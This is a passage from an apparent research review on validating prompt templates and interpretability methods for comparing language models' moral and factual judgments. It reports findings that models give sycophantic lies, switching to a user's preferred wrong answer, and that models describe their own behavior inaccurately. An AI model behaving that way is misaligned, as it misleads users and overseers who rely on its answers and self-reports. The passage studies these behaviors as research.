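share of a head = |effect of that head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

Shares show how the total effect on a pair is distributed across a model's heads, regardless of how large that total is. For example, a head has a share of 0.1 if its effect is 0.2 and the effects sum to 2, or if its effect is 0.1 and they sum to 1.

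The same problem arose with features, which are recurring patterns in hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. In each of 14 dictionaries, Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 features that distinguished moral pairs from neutral ones. They then took 91 of these features from one dictionary for Llama 3.2 1B and swapped the last words of the prompts:

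| Content of the prompt | Last word | Average activation of the 91 features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morally | 0.150 |
| Other normative | morally | 0.108 |
| Neutral | typically (or similar) | 0.001 |
| Neutral | morally | 0.096 |
| Moral | typically | 0.007 |

These features hardly activated on moral prompts once "typically" replaced "morally". They activated on neutral prompts that ended in "morally" almost as strongly as on the other normative prompts. The features had seemed to respond to moral content because the original neutral prompts never contained "morally".

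Later tests on new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries. When the prompt ended in "morally", descriptive phrases such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain" activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Ending it with "socially" instead produced about half the usual activation on moral pairs, and "logically" produced about a third. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost no effect, so the features mostly respond to the word just before the model answers.

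The models may still have features for moral content that the dictionaries missed. On the original pairs, the dictionaries captured a median of only 4% of the difference between the hidden states for the better and worse versions.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

For the main test, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs and put them all in the same templates. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing each pair's intended category. They chose the better version and said whether anyone's conduct or work was being judged. If so, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence.

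The researchers had set three criteria in advance for keeping a pair. At least four of the five annotators had to choose the intended version as better, and at least four had to identify the intended class of standard (moral, non-moral or none). The median moral rating also had to be at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for the others. These criteria left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 other normative and 40 descriptive. The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the other normative pairs.

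In most of the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Removing these pairs makes the comparison cleaner, but the results then provide little evidence about topics that are partly moral and partly something else, as many real topics are.

The 14 models were base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. For each one, the researchers took the ten heads that had looked most moral in the original search and measured their combined share of the effect on the new pairs. A ratio of 1 means that the heads carry the same share in both groups:

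| Groups compared | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral / other normative | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) |
| Other normative / descriptive, about things | 1.19 (1.13 to 1.26) | 1.21 (1.14 to 1.28) |
| Other normative / descriptive, about people | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) |

The brackets give 97.5% intervals in the first row and 95% intervals in the others. Although the researchers chose these heads for their effects on moral pairs, the heads did not carry a larger share for moral pairs than for other normative pairs. Both intervals in the first row fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as no meaningful difference. The evidence for individual models is weaker. Their ratios ranged from 0.70 to 1.22, and only eight models with "morally" and five without it had an interval entirely within 0.8 to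 1.25.

The heads seem to help with evaluation in general, not only with judging conduct. They carried about a fifth more of the effect for other normative pairs than for descriptive pairs about things, such as the taste of strawberries. But when the descriptive pairs were about something good or bad happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, the difference halved in prompts with the word "morally" and vanished in prompts without it. Language models, not the human annotators, checked the pairs about people.

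Liga and colleagues also tested whether the models' preferences depend on these heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the replacement reduced a model's preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs, while replacing ten random heads reduced it by about 1%. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39%. Most of the preference remained in each case, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

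The results also depend on the answer format. When models chose between the two versions as "Option A" and "Option B", replacing the located heads had a larger effect than replacing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs and seven for other normative pairs. Researchers who use forced choice, as Kim and Flanigan did, therefore can't assume that their models rely on the same heads.

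### Shared components, unequal scores

The same experiment shows that a template can favor moral topics even when the model uses the same heads for all of them. The figures below are the median, over the 14 models, of how much more a model favored positive words for the better version of a pair than for the worse one:

| Template | Moral | Other normative | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… is" | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
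| "… is morally" | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Without the cue word, the models separated better from worse about equally well for moral, other normative and descriptive pairs. Adding "morally" strengthened the preference for moral pairs, left it almost unchanged for other normative pairs and nearly halved it for descriptive ones. A researcher who used only the template with "morally" might conclude that models' moral judgments are firmer than their other judgments, even though the cue word produced most of the difference. The word may suit moral phrases better, since it makes little sense to ask whether a harvest is morally good.

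The models can also identify which standard applies to a phrase, even though they use the same heads for every standard. Liga and colleagues prompted them to complete "… is a matter of". For 81 to 92% of the phrases, the models favored the standard the annotators had chosen, compared with 20% expected by chance. In eight models with up to three billion parameters, they found a direction that carried this information. Removing that direction, or replacing it with another standard's, weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, and weakened other preferences less or not at all.

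A further test used matched pairs with the same action but a different victim, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and template, the model judged harm to others significantly more strongly than harm to oneself, and no combination showed a significant difference in the other direction. Moral content can therefore affect the verdict even though the main components are shared.

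Other researchers have found more distinctively moral structure, but they asked different questions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions corresponding to five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in the hidden states of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used violations of social conventions as a control. In every base model, each of the five directions helped distinguish people's posts about its concern. Adding a direction to a model's hidden state also shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

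These results are compatible with shared evaluation heads. A model can represent the kind of moral concern at stake, and that representation can affect its answers, even if the same heads help turn many kinds of concern into a verdict. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the components that produce moral verdicts also produce verdicts about manners or evidence.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six moral concerns in three base models. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral directions partly overlapped. But each probe distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the overlap might reflect emotional salience instead of morality.

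### Is there one direction for truth?

None of these studies shows how models process claims that are true or false, since even the descriptive pairs were not statements of fact. The closest evidence comes from probes that use a model's hidden state to predict whether a statement is true.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and also worked well on the other four. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

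This suggests that moral and factual truth have something in common inside the model, but the two kinds of item used different templates. In the non-ethical items, the user asked for a fact and the assistant stated a true or false claim. In the ethical items, the user described an action from ETHICS and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The probes read the hidden state during the assistant's words, so they tested moral verdicts, but not moral and factual claims in the same wording.

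The difference in wording makes successful transfer more impressive in one respect, because a probe that had learned only the vocabulary of one template should have failed on the other. But the ethical items were short descriptions of conduct that people generally agree about. A probe could succeed by detecting whether most people would accept a statement rather than whether it is true, and if so, even an expressivist could accept the result.

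Probes trained on other kinds of truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, scoring only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then added a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. In a test without the ethical items, such probes scored 0.62 on the finished 70B model but 0.74 on its base version, so later training seems to have made the model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

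A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, including sycophantic lies, so a general truth direction existed even though training on one kind of truth hadn't found it. Ying and colleagues also removed the general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. This revealed directions that worked for one kind of truth but were close to chance on the others. They conclude that general and domain-specific directions coexist, with others in between that work for some domains only. If so, a probe could transfer from facts to morals even if the model doesn't represent the two in the same way, or fail to transfer even if they have something in common.

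The angle between two probes can be misleading too. In the 70B model, a hidden state contains 8,192 numbers, but the data varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can point in very different directions overall and still classify statements alike if they agree on the dimensions that vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by the variation in the data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

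Here a and b are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A researcher who found a moral probe and a factual probe nearly perpendicular might therefore wrongly conclude that the model treats the two kinds of truth differently.

### Truth directions also depend on the template

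*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studied factual and arithmetic statements in four models with two to nine billion parameters. Each statement appeared either alone ("The city of Paris is in France.") or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions under these two templates were almost perpendicular. Ordinary angles can mislead, but probes trained on the bare statements also became much less accurate at some layers when tested on the same statements with the question added.

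Asking the model to assess a statement also helped some probes transfer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on simple facts when the statements stood alone, but averaged 0.96 when the prompt asked for an assessment. Whether two domains seem to share a truth direction can therefore depend on the template. The study by Ying and colleagues used different templates for factual and ethical items, so it is unknown how well the probes would have transferred under a common one.

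Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to domain. In some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements but got nearly every negated one backwards. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country also did poorly on harder statements, scoring 0.57 when the model had to count over five cities. A probe trained on those harder statements scored 0.82. If a factual probe failed on moral dilemmas, the cause might therefore be their difficulty rather than their moral content.

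*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a useful control for wording, which is to train a classifier on the statements' words alone and test how well it transfers. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-English translations, this classifier scored 0.49, while published probes of two models scored 0.97, so the probes had clearly learned more than vocabulary. But when researchers trained probes on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" ones, they scored only 0.07 and 0.55.

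### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe may detect information that has little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with a true-or-false probe for Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's weights alone did not show which features the model used.

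Liga and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of the located heads for the moral pairs, and it identified which of the five standards a pair belonged to in 83% of cases. A classifier trained on the output of ten random heads did equally well. So information about the standard was widespread in the model, but removing the direction that carried it changed moral verdicts by only a few percent.

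Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect answers by adding them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it compared correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use as a single direction. If that is right, finding a direction that works for both morals and facts doesn't show that one process produces both kinds of answer. The questions were all factual, so the experiment doesn't show how these directions affect moral judgments.

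The patching results are also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned ones completed raw text instead of answering in a conversation. Larger models may be organized differently. In the value entanglement study, for example, moral content affected price ratings in several small models but not in the largest closed ones. Some probing work covers models with 70 billion parameters, but outside researchers generally can't examine the internal activity of the leading commercial models.

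None of these experiments patched a model while it judged matched moral and factual claims in the same template. A researcher could do this by inserting pairs such as "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is right", and "Boston is north of Los Angeles" and "Boston is south of Los Angeles", into "How confident are you that {claim}?" If different heads carried the effect in the two domains, treating equal confidence scores as equivalent would need further justification. Even if the same heads carried it, the researcher would still have to check whether the template shifted scores more in one domain than in the other.

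## How are templates validated, and what does each check catch?

Suppose a researcher wants to insert 200 moral and 200 factual claims into the template "How confident are you, from 0 to 100, that {claim}?" and compare the average scores. Each check below catches some of the faults described above and misses others. The researcher can run the checks on a pilot set of claims, then write down the final analysis plan before testing the rest.

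| Step | Fault it detects | Fault it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the construct and the comparison | A claim so vague that any result would support it | A clear definition that the prompt doesn't match | A narrower conclusion |
| 2. Have blind annotators rate every completed question | Awkward, ambiguous or misclassified items | Items that people understand and models misread | Thousands of human ratings |
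| 3. Match topics on consensus, difficulty and familiarity | A gap caused by more disputed or less familiar claims | Differences nobody measured | Many discarded claims |
| 4. Add other normative topics and neutral controls | A gap that isn't specific to morality | Faults that affect only moral claims | More items to write and rate |
| 5. Cross several templates with all topics | A gap that depends on the wording | A bias that all the templates share | Many more model queries |
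| 6. Check known cases | A model that can't use the scale | Errors on claims in the middle of the scale | Very little |
| 7. Compare with another method and other constructs | Consistent scores that measure the wrong thing | Errors that both methods share | A second study |
| 8. Test loadings and intercepts across domains | Scores that respond differently to confidence in each domain | A shift in one domain that is equal in every template | Dozens of models |
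| 9. Fix the analysis in advance | A gap found by trying many analyses | A bad plan carried out faithfully | Less freedom to follow up surprises |

### Stating the claim

*From Prompts to Constructs* sets out a "dual-validity framework" to help researchers decide what evidence a claim needs. The framework combines two traditions in psychology. Researchers in the psychometric tradition ask what a score means, while those in the causal tradition ask whether a study's design justifies concluding that one thing changed another. A topic-swapping study needs both because it uses the score as a measure of confidence and the change of topic as an experiment.

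The framework requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. A researcher who uses a model as a tool, for example to label texts, mainly has to show that the labels are accurate and remain stable when the prompt is reworded. A claim about the model itself, such as "this model is less confident about morals than about facts", also requires experimental controls and evidence that the score reflects confidence. Adding "just as people are" requires matching human data. Using the model to explain how people think would require evidence about the model's internal processes too.

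The framework also lists 22 threats to validity, several of which are easy to overlook when swapping topics. One is treating 1,000 answers from a single model as if they came from 1,000 participants, which makes the results look far more precise than they are. Another is letting the prompt's length or wording change with the topic.

A definition should also state what the construct excludes, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Measuring what Matters* for terms whose meaning people dispute. For the confidence template, the researcher might specify that the score should reflect how sure the model is that an act is wrong, not how gravely wrong the act is. The researcher should also state whether the comparison covers typical moral and factual claims or only claims that people dispute to the same extent.

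### Checking the claims before any model sees them

Annotators should read each completed question without knowing its assigned domain or the expected result. They say whether it sounds natural, restate what it asks and choose a domain. "How confident are you that euthanasia is permissible?" would fail if some annotators took "permissible" to mean "legal". Five annotators (the number Liga and colleagues used) doing all three tasks for 400 claims would give 6,000 responses for one template.

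Simple percentages can exaggerate how well annotators agree. If two annotators each label 90% of the claims "factual" at random, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) therefore recommends measures of agreement that correct for chance. It also advises researchers to train annotators with a written codebook and use disagreements to refine the definition.

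The next step is to match the claims. In this invented example, a model gives the same score to moral and factual claims that are equally disputed, but the two sets contain different proportions of disputed claims:

| | Widely accepted claims | Disputed claims | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60 claims, each scoring 95 | 140 claims, each scoring 60 | 70.5 |
| Factual | 160 claims, each scoring 95 | 40 claims, each scoring 60 | 88 |

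The gap of 17.5 points comes entirely from the mix of claims. Keeping 60 accepted and 40 disputed claims in each domain removes it but discards half the items. Matching also changes what the gap measures. If moral claims really are more disputed than factual ones, the original gap correctly describes the difference in the model's confidence on typical claims, while the matched gap is the difference that remains when the level of dispute is equal.

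Researchers can measure consensus with a survey, and they can estimate familiarity from how often a claim appears in ordinary text or how much probability a model assigns to it. Difficulty is harder to match because most disputed moral claims, unlike factual ones, have no accuracy rate. Researchers may instead have to ask people how hard it was to decide about a claim.

Additional topics help explain any gap that remains after matching. If confidence is also low for "Interrupting a speaker is rude", the gap may apply to evaluative claims in general. If it is low for "Slavery was legal in ancient Rome", the cause may be a distressing or sensitive subject, since that claim is factual. Neutral controls can show what scores the template produces when the model has no relevant information. The researcher could ask about the depth of an invented lake and whether "what Marta did on Tuesday" was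 wrong, pairing each claim with its negation. Each pair should average 50. If the moral pairs average 40 and the factual pairs 50, the template lowers moral scores even without information about the subject.

### Trying the template on models

The easiest test to run on the models themselves uses statements with known answers. "Torturing a child for fun is wrong" and "Paris is in France" should each score close to 100, and their negations close to 0. A model that answers 85 to everything fails this test. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any skill that a benchmark requires but doesn't intend to measure, which here includes using a numerical scale. For example, a researcher can ask how confident the model is that a fair die will land on a number below five, where the right answer is about 67. No moral claim has an agreed correct confidence of 67, so the middle of the scale is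 much harder to check for moral judgments than for factual ones.

Using several templates for every topic is only informative if the templates mean the same thing. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used human answers to judge this. They gave 17 models and 150 Americans questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, in both the original wording and a reworded version. Most models were about as consistent across the two versions as the people were. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

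The same comparison could show whether "certain" can replace "confident". If people give the same answers with both words for factual claims but different answers for moral ones, the two templates are not equivalent for comparing moral and factual judgments.

Testing 400 claims and 200 controls with six templates, three runs and 30 models would require 324,000 answers. That is feasible, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 258,097.

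### Comparing the scores with what models do

Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behavior. Earlier studies had found a mismatch, but they used personality tests written for people, which could have caused it. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. The models rated themselves, and 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

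The models' self-ratings on five traits correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average. On guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

Noisy measurements could have lowered these correlations. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the highest correlation one should expect between them is

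√(r₁ × r₂)

so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at no more than about 0.63 with even a perfect measure of the same thing. In Contreras's study, the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Noise therefore doesn't explain an average of 0.09, although with 25 models the figures for individual traits are imprecise. Verbosity came closest to agreement, at 0.40.

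Validation results can also depend on whether humans or other models provide the comparison ratings. On a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same kind of text. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to validate one model's confidence scores solely by having another model judge how confident the first one sounds.

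Jung and colleagues also found that questionnaire scores can correlate with each other as theory predicts without matching behavior. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and two other expected relationships held. But scores on the moral questionnaire were at best weakly related to the moral concerns that models favored when giving advice about realistic dilemmas. On the sexism and racism questionnaires, the models with the most biased behavior tended to score lowest. A direct question about a sensitive subject may trigger trained caution that an ordinary task doesn't.

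Both the positive and negative results are uncertain. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to nearly 0.8. Jung and colleagues also used only one task for each construct, and some of these tasks are debatable measures themselves, so a mismatch between two measures could come from a flaw in either one. For example, they measured sexism by counting gender-stereotyped words in reference letters.

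A confidence score also has to measure something distinct from other constructs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests this on 56 benchmarks by checking whether those meant to measure the same concept rank models more similarly than those meant to measure different concepts. Because models from the same family tend to have similar scores, the researchers resampled whole families when calculating uncertainty. The confidence template should rank models more like a measure of how firmly they keep their moral verdicts than like a measure of how severely they condemn wrongdoing; otherwise, it may be measuring severity.

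### Loadings, intercepts and the size of the model

If the scale is continuous, comparing averages requires equal loadings and intercepts. For answers in a few ordered categories, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* requires equal thresholds instead, meaning that the same increase in confidence moves the answer from "fairly" to "very" in both domains. A 0-to-100 scale can also need to be treated as ordered categories if models mostly answer 85, 90 or 95.

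These tests rely on differences between models, and size accounts for many of those differences. Moral and factual scores could rise together across models only because larger models score higher on both. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, developed a method for separating size from what a test is meant to measure. It begins with the standard latent factor model:

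x = Lf + e

Here x is a list of one language model's scores on several tests, f is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities, L contains the loadings and e is error. Two mathematics tests have convergent validity if both load on the same capability, and discriminant validity if a history test loads on it less. But when earlier researchers fitted this kind of factor model to language models' scores, one factor loaded heavily on every test and accounted for about 66% of the variation. Kearns suspected that such a general factor mostly reflects the language models' size.

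Computer scientists have a different approach, called scaling laws, which predicts scores from a model's size or from a summary of its other scores. The version Kearns examined has no separate term for measurement error, so the quirks of a test's format become part of the estimated capability. Kearns combined the two approaches:

capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × capability + error

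Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The fitted model did better than the ordinary factor model on indices that penalize complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law version.

A researcher could adapt this to the confidence template by letting model size influence confidence in both domains, which would make the loadings less likely to reflect size alone. But developers often don't publish the sizes of leading commercial models, and models can also resemble each other because they had similar training.

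Kearns also transformed the scores, because a score can't rise above its maximum. Apart from constants, the transformation is

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where B is the score from 0 to 1 and c is the score expected from guessing. With c = 0, moving from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as an increase of 0.75, while moving from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as only 0.41. This matters if models are nearly certain of most factual claims. Their raw factual scores have little room to rise, so the factual loading can look too low even if the template works equally well in both domains. The transformation can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, though, so a model that often answers 100 would need a different treatment.

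### Fixing the analysis

Language models make it easy to repeat a study until it gives an interesting result. A researcher with six templates, three ways of scoring and two ways of handling refusals has 36 possible analyses. If there were no real difference and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. Real analyses share data, which lowers this figure, but it would still be well above 5%.

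The plan should state which templates and models will be included, how refusals will be handled, how large a gap would matter, and what the researcher will conclude if the loadings or intercepts differ. *A validity-guided workflow* includes a form for planning the test of loadings and intercepts. Contreras registered a plan before collecting data and listed every later deviation. Unplanned analyses are still useful, as long as readers can tell which ones they are.

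### What researchers do in practice

Most benchmarks are published without several of these steps. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
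| Took at least some items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned terms whose meaning is contested. These percentages are approximate, since chance-corrected agreement between reviewers who read the same papers averaged only 0.52. Even so, the last row is a serious problem for anyone comparing domains, because readers can't tell a gap from random variation without an estimate of uncertainty.

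Social scientists who use models as measuring instruments check their results more often, but usually in only one way. Desai and colleagues found 27 papers in leading journals that prompted models to measure social concepts, mostly by labeling texts. In 39 of the 50 measurement tasks in these papers, researchers compared the model's output with an existing measure of the same concept, usually human labels. They reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42.

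The comparisons were also sometimes weak. In one, humans had labeled 50 of 68,000 posts. In eight tasks, researchers compared the model with ready-made software, six times without checking whether the software worked on their material. In 29 tasks, they named the concept in a word or short phrase without trying to define it.

One paper used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated the labels only for the concept most important to its main question. Checking the confidence template against factual accuracy and then applying it to moral claims would be a similar mistake. Human labels can't fully validate the template for moral claims, because they can show whether people accept a claim but not how confident a model is in it.

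### When high reliability hides a failed structure

Internal consistency is popular because it requires no outside data. Its usual index, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r (when the items have equal variance):

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose a researcher combines ten moral and ten factual claims into one confidence scale. Within each domain the items correlate at 0.50 across models, but moral confidence is unrelated to factual confidence. The average correlation across all item pairs is then about 0.24, and alpha is 0.86. That alpha would meet most conventional standards for a scale measuring one thing, even though this scale measures two unrelated things.

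Factor analysis examines which items rise and fall together, so it can detect this. Contreras's self-report scales had alphas of at least 0.93, but the five-factor structure fitted the data poorly. The comparative fit index was 0.646 in a flexible test and 0.528 in a strict one; researchers usually want at least 0.90. Contreras considers poor fit normal for broad personality scales and gives more weight to finding the same factors in both halves of the data. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that the factors are stable in those models, not that they correspond to anything in the models' behavior. Contreras also cites Dorner and colleagues, who found high alphas and poor factor structure when models took human personality tests.

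Very consistent answers can be a warning sign. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer a 68-item workplace survey as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then compared the results with a survey of 263 real employees. The models' answers varied too little and were too consistent across items, which inflates statistics like Cronbach's alpha. On a work-engagement scale, the factors from ten of the models matched the human factors no better than they would if the items had been shuffled at random.

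Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that were absent from the human data. Four of them were significant in the models' answers. A moral-factual study could include a similar negative control, such as two sets of factual claims matched on everything the researcher can measure. If the template produces a large gap between the matched sets, a gap of the same size between moral and factual claims is weak evidence that the model treats the two differently.

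Among the tests that Meyer and colleagues gave to models, those with a larger share of reversed items had lower apparent reliability (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). A researcher could therefore get a high alpha by leaving out claims that a confident model should rate low.

### More consistent but no more valid

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that training can improve a model's consistency without improving its moral judgment. They had expected a model that learned to argue better to judge better too. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, each with two duties that could not both be fulfilled, and had a small open model, Gemma 4 4B, argue each one from five ethical perspectives. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged its own answers in pairs. Training then reinforced the answers that did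 best.

The researchers tested the model before and after training on material it hadn't trained on:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options were reordered | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave advice only indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
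| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive in its moral judgments, replacing caveats with words like "must" and "should". But it was just as likely as before to take the narrator's side, more likely to accept the user's premises, and slightly worse at interpreting fables. A researcher who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that the model's moral judgment had become more trustworthy.

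Showing the original model four carefully chosen example answers had an even more lopsided effect. Reordering the options then changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and it favored the narrator less often (26.8%). However, its answers followed the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, and it labeled 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five.

The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the method once, although consistency and validity also diverged in the other two versions. Picking the intended moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as well as moral judgment, and the 3.1-point drop is small. But the conclusion requires only that validity did not rise with consistency, and the other measures show no sign of a general improvement in judgment.

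The gain in consistency was also limited to one kind of task. When the trained model judged which of two arguments was better, it reversed its preference more often after the arguments switched places (38.5%, up from 29.9%). A template that passes an order check on moral dilemmas may therefore fail it on factual questions, so researchers need to run the check in both domains.

### Do methods built for people carry over to models?

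Researchers disagree about whether psychological methods suit language models. Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop new ones, because psychologists calibrated the existing tests on human populations. If measurement invariance fails between people and models, the test may be flawed, or the trait may work differently in models or not exist in them.

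The tests can also fail for practical reasons. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) notes that models often refuse to answer human questionnaires, and that their neutral answers can invalidate a scale that depends on respondents expressing a preference. Many items, such as "I like to go to parties", are about experiences that a model doesn't have.

The evidence from existing tests is mixed. Jung and colleagues describe one study that found a personality test highly reliable and valid in eight of 18 models, and other studies in which the models' answers produced arbitrary factors unlike those found in people. The first study created its sample by having the models adopt random personas, so its results may depend on which personas the researchers chose.

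Replacing the questions isn't enough, because Contreras wrote items specifically for language models and the models' answers still didn't predict their behavior. Meyer and colleagues instead argue that researchers have borrowed psychologists' questionnaires without the mathematical models used to detect when a questionnaire has failed. One of those mathematical models exposed the bias toward one end of the scale.

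Alpha and factor analysis also assume a sample, but nobody has settled what counts as a sample of models, so Jung and colleagues declined to use either method. Kearns used thousands of models but shares some of these doubts. Developers may release only models that did well in private tests, and new models replace old ones so quickly that a factor found this year may not appear next year.

Researchers also disagree about how strictly to apply the tests. *GYROval* cites Meuleman and colleagues against the view that full invariance is too much to ask. They show that ignoring violations can distort the conclusions.

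The objection to human tests is weaker for a moral-factual template, because researchers compare a model's answers with each other and don't need a score of 70 to mean what it would mean for a person. The doubt about sampling remains, but it mainly affects the test of loadings and intercepts. Researchers can do most of the other checks on a single model, such as testing whether, when challenged, it keeps endorsing claims it rated 95 more often than claims it rated 60.
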